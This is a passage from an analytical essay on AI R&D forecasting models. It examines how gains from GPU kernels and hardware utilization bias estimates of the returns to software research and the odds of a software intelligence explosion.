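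The drawback is that modellers would have to guess most of the new parameters, which include a starting utilization for each use, a limit, a rate at which old software loses efficiency, and how quickly AI labour can improve utilization. Public data barely establish whether MFU in large training runs has risen. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) warns that complex models can be more sensitive to their assumptions and harder to understand. It counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model, compared with 8 in its own, and notes that changing one of the 33 can move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. Most plausible kernel gains would move that date much less.

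Folding the gains into compute avoids most of these problems:

compute for each use = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization for that use

The modeller can then leave the software equation unchanged, since it already relies on FLOP-based data. Existing trends in training compute also include utilization gains, at least when analysts count operations from the model's design. This approach is better for a forecast in which developers keep buying chips, because growth in the number and speed of chips far exceeds any likely change in utilization.

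The case for a separate variable is strongest when a simulation fixes the number of chips, as Forethought's does. Higher utilization is then one of the few ways to get more compute, and holding C constant rules it out. Even then, a modeller could start by raising C, the compute for AI researchers and the compute for training by set amounts, up to the hardware limit. Making those amounts depend on AI labour would be worth the extra parameters only if this simple version noticeably changed the forecast.

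## How does the accounting change estimates of the returns to software research?

Counting kernel and utilization gains as software progress would raise estimates of the returns to software research (r) by about 27% in an upper-end case, and by about 9% if utilization has grown 1.1× a year. Neither correction changes whether AI research can keep accelerating, because utilization can't exceed 100%. Other disagreements about r are much larger, especially about how far software research can progress without more compute.

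### How researchers estimate r

The returns to software research are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Eth and Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), use a toy model to show why progress slows down when the returns are below 1 and speeds up when they are above 1. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AIs. If the next two doublings need 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If they need only 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months.

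Outside the toy model, researchers usually start from an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ × A^(−β)

A is efficiency, E is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find. The returns are r = λ ÷ β. If efficiency and effort both grow exponentially, the growth rate of A is constant, so E^λ has to grow exactly as fast as A^β:

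λ × (growth of E) = β × (growth of A)

r = (growth of A) ÷ (growth of E)

Both growth rates are logarithmic. Cumulative effort grows at the same rate as yearly effort in this case, so either rate can be used in the denominator.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates r for five kinds of software. It uses hundreds of data points for Stockfish, a free chess engine. For the other four, it combines an average rate of progress, the only progress data available, with the number of authors publishing in each field. The table gives the paper's median estimates with 90% intervals, and for Stockfish the best fit. I calculated the growth in effort in the first four rows from the paper's simple ratios of growth rates.

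| Software | Efficiency measured in | Efficiency growth | Growth in effort per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | Training FLOP | Doubles every 9 months | 1.9× | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | Amount of training experience | Doubles every 11 months | 1.6× | 1.6 (0.5–3.7) |
| SAT solvers (logic problems) | Comparison with hardware progress | Doubles every 2 years | 1.09× | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) |
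| Linear programming solvers | Solver efficiency | Doubles every 6.3 years | 1.08× | 1.1 (0.2–3.1) |
| Stockfish | Equivalent computing time | 55% a year | 23% | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |

SAT solvers have the highest estimated returns to research (r), even though they improved much more slowly than image classifiers, because far fewer new researchers joined the field. The estimates therefore depend heavily on who counts as a researcher. One average growth rate per field is not enough to test whether the number of authors affects progress at all. Even with 66 yearly data points for the US economy, Erdil and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of research effort on productivity.

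### Chess engines and solvers

The estimates for image classifiers and reinforcement learning leave out faster code, but the one for Stockfish includes it. Erdil and colleagues converted gains in Stockfish's Elo rating, the usual measure of chess strength, into equivalent speed-ups:

efficiency gain = exp(rating gain ÷ 143)

A gain of 99 points therefore counts as a doubling. Halving the engine's search time by examining the same positions faster counts the same as halving it with a search method that examines fewer positions.

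SAT solvers look for a way to make a logical formula true. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 computer, and solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz processor. Each solver had 900 seconds per problem, so both better algorithms and more efficient code helped.

However, the r of 3.5 doesn't use those timings directly. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined that conclusion with Moore's law, under which hardware efficiency doubles every two years, and gave solvers the same doubling time. The estimate can't show how much of the progress came from faster code.

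Stockfish has the lowest r of the five domains even though its estimate includes implementation speed, so including speed does not always produce a high r. Effort is also measured differently for Stockfish, as the number of tests run each day on developers' proposed changes, so its r describes returns to experiments more than returns to people. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives Stockfish more weight than the other domains because Stockfish has the best data.

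Stockfish also shows how a temporary burst of progress can distort estimates of r. Dividing its 55% annual growth in efficiency by the 23% annual growth in testing gives 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of 0.83. With an r of 0.83, that growth in testing can sustain only about 19% annual growth in efficiency. Using the simple ratio therefore means wrongly assuming that the 55% pace could last. A forecaster who estimates r from a period of rising utilization can make the same mistake.

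### From 1.4 to 1.2

Forethought's simulation of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI accelerates its own progress without more hardware, starts from the r of 1.4 for image classifiers. Several adjustments, mostly judgement calls, turn this into a median of 1.2:

| Adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Image-classifier estimate | | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable AI | × 2 | 2.8 |
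| Fine-tuning, prompting and other later improvements | × 1.45 | About 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | About × 0.75 | About 3 |
| The scale of available hardware stops growing | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Software gets closer to its limits by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The doubling for capability comes from small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. The last step assumes that r falls steadily to zero over roughly ten orders of magnitude of further progress. Forethought then uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, which gives about a 60% chance that r exceeds 1.

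The hardware-scale step is the weakest part of the accounting. Forethought argues that researchers could find easy improvements whenever bigger clusters became available, but lose this source of progress when hardware stays the same. To estimate the size of this effect, Forethought divides the 9-month doubling time of Erdil and Besiroglu by the 16 months of Hernandez and Brown, who held capability fixed. But the 95% interval around the 9-month figure runs from 4 to 25 months, so the difference between the two doubling times could be noise. The step cuts r by 44%, which is more than a plausible systems correction would raise it.

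Eth and Davidson had earlier put r at about 1 to 4, and at about 0.5 to 2 with constant hardware. They raised their estimate partly to account for methods that let a model run faster, such as quantization. Forethought's simulation paper makes a similar adjustment in a separate check that counts only efficiency gains. It first lowers r from 1.4 to about 1, because a gain in training efficiency may produce a smaller gain in the efficiency of running models. It then raises r to between 1 and 2 to account for quantization, better caching and other techniques. The starting estimate omits most systems gains, but these later adjustments add some back.

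### How systems work can bias r

An estimate for language models makes the biases easier to calculate. Ho and Whitfill, in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, use data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Spending on compute grew at a logarithmic rate of about 1.3 a year (3.7×) and staff at 0.85 (2.3×), while software efficiency for language models grew at about 1.1 (3×). They give compute about two-thirds of the weight in research effort, based on its share of research spending:

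growth of effort = 2/3 × 1.3 + 1/3 × 0.85 = 1.15

r = 1.1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.96

**Missing output makes r too low.** OpenAI's staff includes people who write kernels and keep clusters running, but the figure of 3× a year measures savings in FLOP and misses most of what they produce. In an upper-end case, systems work adds another 1.35× a year, the rate Epoch AI took from a staff poll for its 2023 forecasting model. The natural logarithms of 3 and 1.35 are 1.10 and 0.30, so measured growth rises by 27% and r rises from 0.96 to 1.22.

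Reported MFU has been roughly flat since 2020, so 1.35× a year is hard to defend as growth in utilization. With the 1.1× a year that Epoch AI tentatively found, r rises by only 9%, to 1.04. If the same percentage increases in r applied across Forethought's whole range, the 1.35× case would raise the median from 1.2 to 1.5 and the chance that r exceeds 1 from about 58% to 69%. The 1.1× case would raise that chance to 62%.

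Including systems engineers in the denominator is misleading only when their share of the staff changes, because r depends on how fast effort grows, not on its level. If their share stays constant, total staff grows at the same rate as the number of other researchers. Suppose instead that a developer goes from 90 algorithm researchers and 10 systems engineers to 140 and 60, while FLOP efficiency doubles. Total staff also doubles, so r appears to be 1. But the number of algorithm researchers grew by a factor of only 1.56, which gives an r of about 1.6 for their work.

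This problem matters less for the image-classifier estimate, which measures effort by the number of people publishing on both computer vision and deep learning. Many engineers who write NVIDIA's libraries probably don't publish on both, so they wouldn't be counted.

**Temporary gains make r too high.** Suppose a forecaster includes the 1.35× yearly gain in MFU and extrapolates the resulting r of 1.22 to predict accelerating progress. At that rate, a developer that starts at 40% MFU would reach the 100% limit in about three years. After that, r would fall back to 0.96, even though algorithms had become no harder to improve.

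The allowance for quantization has the same weakness, since developers can move from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers only once. Estimates based on prices can also include temporary gains. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that the cost of running a language model of a given quality has halved every 3.6 months, and they average it with the slower trend in training FLOP to get a doubling time of six months. The price trend reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins as well as better kernels. They use the average to estimate the speed of software progress, not in their main estimates of r. If r were calculated by dividing that speed by growth in researchers, it would include those gains.

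**Recording experiment compute at peak rates can bias r in either direction.** If utilization rises, researchers can run more experiments on the same chips, so an analyst who records only peak rates understates the growth in effort and overstates r. If utilization falls, perhaps because experiments move to new chips before anyone has tuned the code, the error reverses.

Ho and Whitfill measure compute by spending instead of peak performance, so they leave out both the falling price of computation and changes in utilization. If OpenAI's peak performance per dollar grew 1.49× a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for AI chips, its compute grew at a rate of 1.7 instead of 1.3. That lowers the estimated returns to software research, r, from 0.96 to 0.78. Adding 1.1× growth in utilization lowers r only slightly more, to 0.74.

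For effective compute, measuring everything in FLOP gives the same answer as measuring everything in chip time. For r, the two schemes give different answers. The table assumes that spending tracks peak compute, to isolate the effect of utilization:

| Growth in utilization | FLOP throughout | Output per FLOP, compute at peak | Chip time throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
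| 1.1× a year | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| 1.35× a year | 0.81 | 0.96 | 1.22 |

Higher utilization lowers the estimated returns to software research, r, in the FLOP scheme because it means researchers had more experiment compute to produce the same algorithmic progress. It raises r in the chip-time scheme, which counts the utilization gain as part of what the researchers produced. Both schemes describe the past correctly, but the FLOP scheme is safer to extrapolate because algorithms can keep improving after utilization reaches its limit.

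None of these values applies directly to a company whose compute has stopped growing. If only AI labour grows, Ho and Whitfill multiply r by labour's one-third weight, which reduces 0.96 to 0.32. Even the highest value in the table becomes 0.41, so r stays below 1 however systems efficiency is counted. Forethought makes a much smaller cut for the same problem, from 4 to 3, partly because it thinks the number of experiments near the scale of leading models hasn't been growing anyway.

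That disagreement affects r far more than kernels do. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r could also be too low, because it counts only OpenAI's effort even though OpenAI uses ideas from elsewhere. They think academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the measured growth in effort and raise r.

### Progress that came from larger training runs

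Anson Ho argued in Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026 that most estimates of r give researchers credit for progress that came from scaling up training. If a new architecture's efficiency advantage over an old one grows as training runs get larger, measured software progress continues even when nobody invents anything. In a software intelligence explosion with constant compute, that part of the progress would stop.

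To see how much this could matter, split software growth in two:

growth of A = growth from new ideas + s × growth of training compute

Here s is the percentage gain in efficiency from 1% more training compute. It is about 0.39 for the transformer when measured against the older LSTM. Training compute grows 5× a year, or 1.61 in natural log units, so scale alone would contribute 0.63 (0.39 × 1.61) of the 1.1 yearly log growth in efficiency. Subtracting that contribution lowers r from 0.96 to 0.41. This is close to a worst case, because s depends on the reference model and is near zero when the reference is an ordinary transformer.

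Ho also now thinks software progress is closer to 10× a year than 3×, which he expects to raise r several-fold. Going from 3× to 10× is about a 2.1-fold increase on a logarithmic scale, still far larger than the 27% from systems work. Given both arguments, Ho considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than before, though he still gives a roughly 15% chance that software will improve by five orders of magnitude in a year. Better training data might also continue to produce gains without larger runs.

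Ho writes that existing models don't explicitly treat larger training runs as a source of software progress. But Forethought roughly allows for much the same effect when it cuts its estimate from 3 to 1.7 to account for constant hardware scale, so applying Ho's correction to Forethought's 1.2 would count part of the effect twice.

Better kernels can also produce this kind of progress by allowing larger runs, but only until the chips are fully used.

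### Why utilization doesn't change the threshold

Forethought's equation for research, described in the previous section, shows what happens when utilization has a limit. Let A be software efficiency per FLOP and U be utilization, with a fixed number of chips. Better software and better utilization both let the developer run more AI researchers, so AI labour is proportional to A × U. Experiment compute is proportional to U alone. With α as labour's weight, research input is:

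(A × U)^α × U^(1−α) = A^α × U

Raising this to the power λ and multiplying by A^(−β) gives:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λα − β) × U^λ

Progress can keep accelerating only if the exponent of A is positive, which requires λα ÷ β to exceed 1. This ratio is r for labour alone. With Forethought's median values, it is 0.3 ÷ 0.25, or 1.2. Utilization multiplies the speed of progress by U^λ but doesn't appear in this condition. The factor U^λ stops growing once utilization reaches its limit.

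Suppose MFU rises from 40% to 80%, both for experiments and for running AI researchers. With λ = 0.6, research becomes 1.5 times as fast. If λα ÷ β is 0.8, progress starts from a higher speed but still slows down. If the ratio is 1.2, progress would accelerate even without the rise in MFU. That rise is one doubling, while Forethought thinks software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or 20 to 53 doublings.

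One doubling of MFU can still have a large effect on the pace of research. With Forethought's median values, the exponent of A is 0.05, so each doubling of software speeds up research by only 3.5%. Software would have to double 12 times to match the speedup from one doubling of MFU. In the full simulation, this would take even longer because r falls as software approaches its limits.

A short period of rising utilization could therefore look like a much stronger feedback loop. If each doubling of software comes with a quarter of a doubling in utilization, the exponent of A rises from 0.05 to 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.25, or 0.20, and the apparent r for labour rises from 1.2 to 1.8. Forethought's median assumptions imply that software would initially double about every 11 days after full automation. At that pace, MFU would go from 40% to 80% in about a month and a half, and r would then return to 1.2.

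Doubling utilization doubles both labour and compute, so it doubles total research input under any formula with constant returns to scale, however easily labour can replace compute. But utilization matters more when the two are hard to substitute. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, one formula that treats labour and compute as complements implies that even unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. If better kernels then doubled experiment compute, the maximum would rise to about 60-fold, before allowing for diminishing returns. Better kernels would be one of the few ways left to speed up research, but they couldn't do so indefinitely.

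### Could developers keep making room for better kernels?

New architectures keep creating more optimization work, but counting the utilization recovered by that work as another source of growth would count it twice. Suppose a new design needs a quarter of the FLOP but runs at 25% MFU, while the old one ran at 50%. At first the developer gains only 2× per chip. Better kernels then restore MFU to 50%, raising the gain to 4×, but A already includes the full 4×. A developer can repeat this cycle any number of times without ending up with higher utilization than before.

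The objection does point to a risk in the other direction, because utilization could fall almost without limit if new designs suit the chips less and less well. With Forethought's median values, the acceleration would disappear if utilization halved once for every 12 doublings of software. Automated kernel work might therefore be necessary to keep r above 1, even though it can't raise r permanently because utilization has an upper limit.

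Shorter number formats raise the limit itself. On a recent NVIDIA chip, going from 40% of the 16-bit peak to 100% of the 4-bit peak would multiply useful operations by 10, or 3.3 doublings, and speed up research about 4×. If a future chip could do 1-bit arithmetic at 16 times its 16-bit rate, and models trained equally well on it, the total possible gain would still be only 5.3 doublings. A simulation with fixed hardware also rules out formats that the existing chips don't support. Developers have already achieved some of this gain by training in 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic.

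The strongest case for including more systems progress assumes that hardware stops changing. Engineers now spend much of their time retuning software for new chips and larger clusters, and fixed hardware would free them for other work. If a quarter of a developer's research staff moved from retuning to algorithms, research labour excluding retuning would grow 1.33×. Under Forethought's equation, that would give research a one-time speedup of about 9%. After full automation, when AI has already increased labour 900-fold, the extra people would make little difference.

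The engineers could instead keep improving kernels, and their gains would no longer have to offset losses. If their work has improved efficiency by 1.35× a year, MFU would rise from 40% to 80% in 2.3 years at the human pace, and much sooner with AI doing the work. The upper-end correction is therefore most plausible just after hardware stops changing. A modeller can represent that period by raising U directly and leaving r unchanged, so that the gain ends when the chips are fully used.
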